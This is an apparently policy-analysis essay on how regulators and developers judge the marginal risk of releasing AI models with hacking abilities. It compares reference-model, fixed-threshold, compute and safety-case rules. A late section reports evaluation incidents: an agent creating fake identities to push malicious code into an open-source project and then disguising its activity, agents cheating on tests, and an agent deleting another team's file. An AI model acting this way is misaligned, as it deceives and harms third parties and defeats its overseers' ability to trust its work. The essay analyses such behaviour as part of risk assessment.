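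The evidence on hacking is less complete. Without results for other open models, the study could not measure how much gpt-oss added to the hacking capabilities already available. It showed only that gpt-oss was too weak for any addition to matter much. The researchers also acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model.

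They advised developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level. Risk can build up in the same way across a series of AI models or medical devices when a developer compares each one only with the one before it.

### What open models could do a year later

The study was reassuring largely because no model OpenAI had evaluated came close to the company's High level for hacking. By the summer of 2026, open models were much more capable. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of 10 runs. The results are not directly comparable because OpenAI had used different simulations, but its models had failed even on four simulations that it classed as easy.

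Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai then published them under a license that lets anyone modify the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control what people did with the weights. Two weeks is much shorter than the 135 days that Anthropic's disclosure process can allow between reporting a flaw and publishing its details.

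In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a new closed model that could do the same might correctly say that its marginal risk was small because GLM-5.3 was already available, but Firefox users would still be in danger until they received the update.

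### Whether the available help is really similar

Two models with similar test scores may not be equally useful to an attacker, partly because a closed model's safeguards may prevent the attacker from using its abilities. Suppose a closed model can complete 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 90 percent of an attacker's requests. If the attacker cannot retry blocked requests, they can use the model to complete only 6 percent of the tasks. An open model that can complete 30 percent would add 24 percentage points to what the attacker can do, even though it is only half as capable as the closed model.

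In its biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It treated that version as an upper limit on what attackers could get from o3 by defeating its safeguards or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. Using this limit as the baseline is reasonable if o3's safeguards are weak, but if they are strong, it makes a new open model look less risky than it is. A restricted model such as Mythos Preview should not count as available to ordinary criminals at all.

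Safeguards can also block defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping. GLM-5.2 was useful even though more capable models existed. A comparison of test scores would therefore miss some of the benefits and risks that an open release can add.

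The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saying that systems that stop one attack can help fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can. Open models help some defenders, but those with the skills and staff of an AI company will benefit much sooner than most.

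Equally reliable models can differ greatly in cost. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs on hacking tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time. The average cost per task was $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Opus. Judged only by success rate, DeepSeek adds nothing to what people could already do, even though its lower price makes a large difference to an attacker with little money.

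Scores can also combine partial and complete successes. In the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's engine, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 could help with some steps in building an exploit, but the closed models could also build exploits that run any code the attacker chooses.

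On other tasks, Kimi K3 was much more useful. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong results on short technical tasks, including some in browser exploitation. The model was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Someone who already has access to a network might get similar help from Kimi K3 and a closed model, while someone who needs a new exploit for Chrome might not. Kapoor and colleagues start with a threat model because the available help may be enough for one kind of attack and not for another.

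### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters to the argument because anyone who can run an open model can use its abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. The best open model on Epoch's index was GLM-5.3, launched in August. The estimate would put it roughly level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

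On a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI found that open models had been about four months behind on average since January 2026, up from its October 2025 estimate of about three months. The 8-point gap on its general index was similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI (2026) evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at the time, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

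AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. In the simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

| Tester and date | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
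| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of leading open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of leading open models | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two organizations use different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again.

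The choice of tests can change the estimated gap between open models and the frontier by months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models train them to do well on public tests. If so, public benchmarks make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, which makes the marginal risk of a new release look smaller.

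CAISI and AISI did not convert Kimi K3's results into a gap in months. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2. It came out a month after GLM-5.2, so the best open model can improve considerably between one estimate of the gap and the next.

### Models that have not appeared yet

Releasing a model with a dangerous ability today gives attackers extra time to use it, even if, as developers sometimes argue, the ability will soon be available anyway. Suppose attackers with a certain ability would do $50 million of damage a month, and an open model with that ability is due in six months. Releasing a model that gives them the ability now would add $300 million of damage. The total would be higher if the open model were late, or if defenders could have used those six months to repair their software.

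AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. This works only if the closed models' safeguards hold in the meantime. Otherwise, attackers get the same capabilities at the same time as defenders.

Predictions about when a rival will catch up are also uncertain. If open models stayed six to seven months behind in hacking, one would have matched Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Booz Allen expects most models to manage its full attack by March 2027. Forecasts like this give defenders good reason to hurry, but they are a weak basis for releasing a model early, because the forecast may be wrong and the developer may not be able to undo the release.

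### How a release affects other developers

The argument also assumes that a release will not influence anyone else. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. Attackers will do $100 million of damage a year if either company releases its model, and no more than that if both do, because the same attackers can use either model. Each company expects the other to release its model and concludes that its own would add no damage. Both release their models, and neither accepts responsibility for any of the $100 million.

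If each company would have waited as long as the other did, both were wrong to treat the other's release as inevitable. Even if B was going to release its model regardless, A could make things worse by going first, because B might release sooner to keep up or use A's model to improve its own. Because of this second risk, Anthropic's classifiers look for attempts to train rival models on Fable 5's answers.

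Each release also adds to what is available when the next developer decides whether to release a model. A closed model can become unavailable again, as Fable 5 did in June, and a developer that had used it as a comparison would have to reconsider. An open model such as GLM-5.3 cannot be withdrawn, so every later release has to add more before it makes a noticeable difference.

Judging releases only by the harm they add also leaves no one responsible for the total. If ten models each raise the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, the combined increase is up to 5 points, though each developer can fairly call its own contribution small. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes the problem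 visible, but one company cannot reduce the total much by itself.

### Rules that allow for rivals' releases

Some developers have built marginal risk into their safety frameworks, with conditions for relaxing safeguards or going ahead with a risky model because of what rivals have done. When it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, OpenAI explained that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to meet four conditions:

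- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the risks it faces are no longer the same.
- It must tell the public about the adjustment.
- It must conclude that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- Its safeguards must remain "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

In May 2026 OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

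The clause applies only after a rival has released a system, so OpenAI cannot use it in anticipation of a release. OpenAI must also make a public statement, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But the requirement to stay "more protective" than the rival may constrain OpenAI very little if the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival blocks 20 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95 percent, OpenAI could drop to 30 percent and still be more protective. Only the condition on overall risk could rule that out, and OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

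Anthropic's policy has a different kind of condition, which applies if Anthropic considers the "absolute level of risk being imposed industry-wide" to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal risk is low. Anthropic must then publish how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, and the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy also requires extra approval when such an argument plays a major role.

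These conditions concern disclosure and approval. Unlike OpenAI's, they do not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's or to find that overall risk will not rise. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where it has not specifically committed to pausing.

Other parts of the policy use comparisons with rivals to raise standards. These parts cover "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection. Neither commitment applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one of these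 competitors can't make the argument. That is the most likely situation in a race between several companies, and the one in which a marginal-risk argument is most tempting.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 rewrite, points out that Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not keep.

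Google DeepMind gave a broader warning in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Under that wording, Google DeepMind could change course even if no rival had released a dangerous model.

Meta announced the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026). The framework requires staff to identify a "reference class" of comparable models, both Meta's own and other companies', and use it to anticipate a new model's risks. One of the ways a model can reach Critical, the framework's top level, also involves comparison. It applies if deploying the model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

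Taken literally, that definition would no longer cover a model once a rival's model enabled the same attack. Meta's model could still count as High if it would "substantially contribute" to the attack, and Meta would then have to reduce the risk to its Moderate level or lower before deploying it. A rival's release might therefore loosen Meta's restrictions on developing and handling the model, but would not by itself allow Meta to deploy it without safeguards.

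### Baselines fixed at a past date

Another way to deal with a rising baseline is to fix it at a particular date, as OpenAI does for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT came out after that, so a new model can reach High even if earlier chatbots already provide the same help.

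OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for automated AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and to keep up that pace for several months.

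Fixing the baseline at a past date keeps gradual progress visible but makes experiments harder. To measure how much more a model helps people than the tools of 2021 did, researchers need a comparison group that works without modern AI. Search engines now show AI-generated answers, and even if researchers restrict which websites participants use, participants may remember things they learned from a chatbot. Researchers could reuse results from an old comparison group, but those participants may have had different skills from the new ones.

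Defenses also change. A company that makes DNA to order may screen customers more carefully now than it did in 2021, so an experiment that measures only what participants learn could overstate how much the model raises their chance of success. The baseline should assume that attackers have AI tools from a fixed date but face current defenses. Otherwise, the comparison will describe an attack that is no longer possible.

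The biggest drawback of a fixed baseline is that it cannot show how much good restricting one more model would do. Once several open models give substantial help compared with 2021, every equally capable new model will cross the threshold too. Strong safeguards on the newest one would inconvenience researchers, while attackers could use the others. OpenAI's clause about rivals lets the company respond by adjusting the safeguards it requires, without changing the threshold or ceasing to call the ability High.

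The baseline date is less clear for hacking. OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks". If "existing" refers to 2025, when OpenAI wrote the rule, the baseline is fixed. If it refers to the day OpenAI tests the model, a rival's model could remove a bottleneck first, and an equally capable OpenAI model would then not meet that part of the definition. OpenAI could settle this by specifying a year, as it did for biology.

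Meta avoids choosing a baseline year by comparing the cost and time of a cyberattack with what would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". This prevents rivals' models from lowering the measured risk, but testers have to estimate what attackers could do without frontier AI. That estimate will become harder to check as AI becomes part of the ordinary tools attackers and defenders use.

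## Arguments for and against a single comparison point

Naming one model and keeping it as the reference stops the baseline from rising with every release. Officials can still ask whether a new model is as capable as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview, whatever else has come out since April 2026. The arguments for this approach are that ranking two models is easier than estimating the harm either could do, that a real model is more concrete than a written description, that one reference treats every developer alike, and that comparisons are quick. These claims are all partly true, but they depend on conditions that a single reference model often fails to meet.

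### Ranking models instead of estimating harm

Ranking two models is easier than estimating harm directly, because testers only have to give both models the same tasks. To estimate harm, officials would need to know how many people would use a model for attacks, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do, which hacking tests do not measure. David Slater of the security testing company Armadin told Axios that testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

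But a ranking can't show whether a model is too dangerous until someone has judged the reference model, R, and a mistake in that judgment carries over to every later decision. Suppose officials assess ten models separately, with a 10 percent chance of misjudging each. On average they get one wrong, and they almost never get all ten wrong. If they instead judge only R, with the same chance of error, and decide the ten cases by comparison, they still average one mistake, but there is a 10 percent chance that all ten decisions are wrong.

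In practice the difference is smaller, because separate assessments often rely on the same flawed tests. A shared mistake is also easier to correct. If new evidence shows that R was less dangerous than its developer thought, officials can revise one judgment and reconsider every decision that relied on it. This helps much less if they wrongly judged R to be safe and cleared open-weight models on that basis, because nobody can recall those models.

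Ranking also becomes harder when models have many relevant skills. Suppose a new model, M, is about as good as R overall, and each is equally likely to be ahead in any of five independent skills. The chance that M is ahead in none of them is 1 in 32. Real skills tend to go together, so the true chance is higher. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 scored above Mythos Preview on a few tests despite being weaker overall. Comparing models only on the skill that leads to the harm avoids this problem, but other dangers then need their own references.

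### A real model instead of a written description

Testers may disagree about what counts as a "reasonably well-defended" target, and a reference model leaves less room for interpretation. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench to run arbitrary code, and testers can check whether a new model does as well on the same 41.

Most outsiders cannot repeat the Mythos Preview half of that comparison, because they have no access to the model. They have to rely on published scores, which also depend on the harness and computing budget used in testing. The baseline model's maker decides who can use it, which version they get and when to retire it. Anthropic moved its Project Glasswing partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 only two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

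Software engineers have a similar problem when they compare a new release with an old one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises them to keep the old release working and rerun at least part of it each time, to separate changes in the software from changes in the test. For example, the baseline model R might complete 60 of 100 tasks in April but only 40 of the same tasks in October. Since R has not changed, the test setup probably has. If a new model M completes 50 in October, comparing it with R's April score would make M look weaker than R when it is probably stronger.

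A public testing body could solve the access problem by keeping a frozen copy of R, or by getting the developer to keep one running, and testing other companies' models against it. AISI and CAISI already test closed models with their safeguards off. But holding a copy gives thieves another place to steal a restricted model from.

R will eventually have to be replaced, if only because its old software will stop working with new tests. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, recommends a "bridge test" that compares the new reference directly with the old one. Small shifts can still add up over several replacements, but with bridge tests everyone can see how far the standard has moved.

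### When defenses improve

How dangerous the baseline model is depends partly on the software it attacks. Suppose that in April it could exploit 1,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and that by October defenders have fixed 800 of them. An equally capable model released in October could exploit only 200 of the original flaws. A restriction that was justified in April might no longer be, especially since it would also keep defenders from using the new model.

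Defenders do not automatically catch up, though. Rosen and Covino argue that restricted access, as in Project Glasswing, gives them an advantage only if agencies and companies share information quickly enough to patch flaws in time. Developers also keep writing code with new flaws, and some hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody updates. Attackers can study a published fix to work out how to attack machines that don't have it yet. A given level of hacking ability could therefore become more dangerous for some targets and less dangerous for others.

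Testers might try to account for better defenses by rerunning R on updated systems, but this can make the rule worse. Suppose R broke into 60 of 100 simulated systems in April but only 25 after they were updated. A rule that restricts every model matching R would now restrict a model that breaks into 25 of the updated systems, even though R could break into far more when it was restricted.

It would be better to keep the original result of 60 as the limit and test new models on the updated systems. A model as capable as R would then break into about 25 and could be released. If defenses had instead got worse, a model less capable than R could reach 60 and need restrictions. The limit comes from R's original result, but nobody has to run R again, so the rule has in effect become a fixed threshold. Keeping the simulated systems realistic is the harder job, because defenders do not improve at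 the same pace everywhere.

### Equal treatment and the advantage of incumbents

A single reference model makes it harder for officials to favor one company. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a team without a consistent policy can accept a fault in one release and reject the same fault in a release it likes less. The US government faced suspicion of favoritism in June 2026 because it treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber differently.

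The same rule can still burden some companies much more than others. A $500,000 review takes 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with $5 billion in sales, but 5 percent at one with $10 million. The maker of R can also compare its new models with R throughout development, which gives it an advantage over competitors without access to R.

In a commentary on OpenAI's June proposal for mandatory evaluations, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology compared audits and evaluations before release to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers. She wrote that whether such rules protect new companies or entrench established ones depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance.

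According to Fortune, some smaller developers also fear that government review will lead buyers to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". An exemption might not help developers of open models, because customers could see the lack of a review as a disadvantage.

A high threshold would exempt most small companies from the process, and a public body could test the others for free. Khan counts only about five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. These remedies have little to do with the choice between a reference model and a fixed danger threshold. Either standard can favor incumbents if entrants have to pay for the tests or cannot find out what the standard is.

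### Quick decisions

Testers can run a set of hacking tasks in days, so officials can decide well before the next model arrives, whereas a full assessment may take too long for that.

The comparison becomes less informative as models surpass R by a wider margin. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's hardest simulated attack, which targeted a well-protected company network. The earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, failed every time.

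In June, the US government asked for limits on Sol because it seemed "Mythos-like." By December, two newer models could reliably do something that Sol could not do at all. Comparing them with Mythos Preview would show that they were above the threshold, but it would not help anyone choose between public release with strong classifiers, access for selected partners and no release.

A quick comparison with the baseline model is still useful for deciding which models to hold for closer testing, since a mistaken hold costs only a few weeks of sales. An outdated baseline matters little here, as long as the full assessment that follows does not rely on it alone.

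### Models with similar abilities can behave differently

A hacking comparison measures what two models can do, but they may use the same ability in very different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were among the best performers in AISI's simulated network attacks, with Sol ahead. In another set of AISI hacking tests in late July 2026, most of the serious misbehavior came from Mythos 5.

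AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had open access to the internet to download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers and had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. Agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two.

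In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security staff discovered the incident because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

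The count of 17 actions to two is a poor measure of how much more often Mythos 5 misbehaved than Sol, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and AISI ran Mythos 5 more often. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, and Sol did so in one of 35, or 3 percent.

A difference at least that large would occur about 2 percent of the time if the models were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One early decision could therefore have led to misbehavior in several of the nine runs. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended task,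 though agents sometimes misbehaved even when the prompt was correct.

These tests, designed to measure hacking ability, show that a leading model can deceive real people to reach a goal without being asked to. They cannot show how often Mythos 5 would do so in ordinary use, because AISI had created unusually permissive conditions and could not be sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

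Earlier results point the other way. *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"; 茄子, 2026) gives figures from AISI's July study of cheating, in which five models each did 475 hacking runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of its runs, compared with 7.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is a different model from Mythos 5, and most of this cheating was less serious than the July incident, which included attempts to deceive real people. The label "Mythos-class" is therefore little help in predicting how a model will behave.

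AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. AISI thinks the details of training have a large effect on cheating. An automated monitor searched the run records for cheating and probably missed some, so the true rates may be higher. This study is better than the incident for comparing models because it includes many runs of each model and counts the same kind of behavior throughout. But the tasks were all hacking challenges, so the rates may not apply to other work.

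The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026, tests how often agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. Its main figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

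| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate might not be far from Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is much too large to be chance. The two versions of Claude Opus in the table have very different rates, which is a reason to test each new version even when the previous one behaved well.

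Gray Swan tests all the models on the same scenarios, so its results can show which are more inclined to take shortcuts. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The results do not show which models are capable of a major cyberattack, or whether a model that behaves well in these scenarios would also behave well when more was at stake.

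Models that rarely cheat may still do badly on other safety tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, even though they cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical weapons. The rate was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51 percent chance of getting through at least once with Astra and a 95 percent chance with Neon.

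The wording of the instructions can change these results greatly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks with three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. As the instructions became stricter, cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent overall, but four models cheated more. Two testers who use different instructions could therefore rank the same models differently.

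A model's behavior matters more for some dangers than for others. A criminal will tell a model to attack, so the model's ability and safeguards matter more than whether it would attack unprompted. When a company gives an agent access to company systems, the main danger may be a strong tendency to take forbidden shortcuts, and comparing the agent's hacking ability with R's would not reveal that tendency.

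### Several reference models

A regulator could use a separate reference model for each kind of danger, such as one for hacking and another for biology. It could also use several for the same danger, so that no single company's model set the standard. If one turned out to be a poor choice or became unavailable, the regulator could still use the others.

The main weakness of using several reference models is that more comparisons produce more false alarms. Suppose a rule restricts any model that matches at least one of five references, and each comparison has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a match. The chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Requiring a match with at least three of the five would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but it would miss models that were dangerous in only one way. The regulator also has to judge every reference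 model and keep it running.

### Fixed thresholds based on threat models

A fixed threshold can describe the harm directly. For example, a rule could restrict any model that lets a criminal with $5,000 break into a typical small company. Such a rule accounts for price and safeguards.

The main weakness is that somebody has to decide where danger begins and then show whether a model has crossed that line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that left it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a model was "sufficiently below" a threshold. The threshold was fixed, but "sufficiently" left a lot of room for judgment. Khan similarly criticized OpenAI's federal proposal for relying on the term "severe risk" without defining it.

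Some dangers are easier to express as a rate of change than as a level of ability. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for AI that speeds up a company's own AI development. The rate of progress is the gain in capability between two of the company's models divided by the time between them:

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the capabilities of the earlier and later model, and t₁ and t₂ are their release dates. A company reaches the threshold if r is at least five times an earlier baseline rate and the models are at least three months apart. If its models used to improve by 10 points a year, a gain of 15 points in 3.6 months (0.3 years) would be a rate of 50 points a year, just enough to reach the threshold. If the company releases models less than three months apart, it measures the gain from an older one. Because the baseline is a past rate of progress, no model has to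 stay available for testing, but the result depends on a capability scale on which 10 points always represent the same gain in capability.

### Training-compute thresholds

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on the amount of computation in a training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that a threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Developers can estimate computation even before training starts.

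The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ is therefore above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A US federal order also set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but it is no longer in force. Crossing these thresholds leads to duties such as risk assessment and reporting, but does not by itself stop a release.

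The main weakness of compute thresholds is that training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the later model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), some experts want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ because it will otherwise cover too many models, and the AI Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically. Regulators also have no independent technical way to check the computation that developers report.

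Developers can also shift computation from training to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the European rule nor the former federal one takes account of the computation a model uses when it answers. Sampling many answers or reasoning for longer can improve a model's performance, so a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. Developers can also get strong performance without crossing the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models or expanding a model after its initial training.

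### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not cause a major cyberattack", and breaks it into smaller claims, each of which must be supported with evidence. These might be that the model cannot attack well-defended networks, that classifiers stop most attempts to attack weaker ones, and that thieves cannot steal the weights.

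A safety case can cover safeguards, the model's behavior, who will use it and the state of defenses, all of which a capability comparison leaves out. It can also include a reference model as one piece of evidence without making the whole decision depend on it.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it, and a reviewer may not notice what is missing. Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If a safety case needs eight independent claims to be true and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all eight are true is only about 66 percent. Developers can reduce this problem by adding protections that back each other up, so that one false claim doesn't defeat the whole argument.

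*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes safety cases from AI alignment researchers for making limited use of what older industries have learned. A safety case also takes much longer to write and check than a comparison with R.

### Three models under four rules

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether three new models need a full review before release. Alder is expensive and well protected. Birch is a cheap open-weight model. Cedar is a mid-sized model that is unusually good at biology.

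| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking into a test network, per attempt | 22% | 4% | 8% |
| Dangerous biology tasks completed, out of 100 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Cost per attempt to break in | $1,000 | $20 | $500 |
| Share of harmful requests that safeguards block | 98% | 0% | 80% |
| Operations used in training | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ |

Testers measured the hacking and biology scores with safeguards off. Birch's safeguards count for nothing because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

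The reference model, R, breaks into the test network in 20 percent of attempts. With a margin of 2 points, the single-reference rule requires a review for any model that succeeds at least 18 percent of the time. Alder therefore needs a review, and the other two models can go ahead.

The rule with several references adds a second reference model, which completes 50 of the 100 biology tasks, with a margin of 5. Cedar completes 55, so it now needs a review as well.

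The fixed threshold selects any model that gives a criminal with $5,000 at least a 50% chance of breaking into the network. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the criminal pays for blocked attempts too.

- With Alder, the criminal can afford five attempts. Safeguards reduce the success rate to 22 percent × 2 percent, or 0.44 percent per attempt, which gives a total chance of about 2 percent.
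- With Birch, the criminal can afford 250 attempts at 4 percent each. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.9 percent.
- With Cedar, the criminal can afford ten attempts at 8 percent × 20 percent, or 1.6 percent each, for a total of about 15 percent.

Only Birch needs a review. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations selects Alder and Birch but not Cedar.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
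|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference model | Review | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Several reference models | Review | Go ahead | Review |
| Fixed threshold for hacking | Go ahead | Review | Go ahead |
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ | Review | Review | Go ahead |

The four rules would often give the same result for real models. All four would require a review of a cheap model with no safeguards that outperformed both reference models after a very large training run. The results differ in this example because danger, ability and training size do not increase together.

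Using a single reference leads to the worst mistake in this example. The rule flags the model with the strongest safeguards but allows Birch to be released, even though a criminal with $5,000 would almost certainly succeed with Birch and nobody could recall it. A stricter margin would not solve this, because to catch Birch the rule would have to flag every model with a success rate of 4 percent or more.

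The fixed threshold misses Cedar because it is based only on a hacking threat. The regulator could add a biology threshold that selects any model able to complete at least 10 of the 100 tasks with its safeguards on. Cedar would complete about 11 and need a review. But if its safeguards blocked 82 percent of requests instead of 80, it would complete just under 10 and be released without one, so a small error in measuring the safeguards could change the decision.

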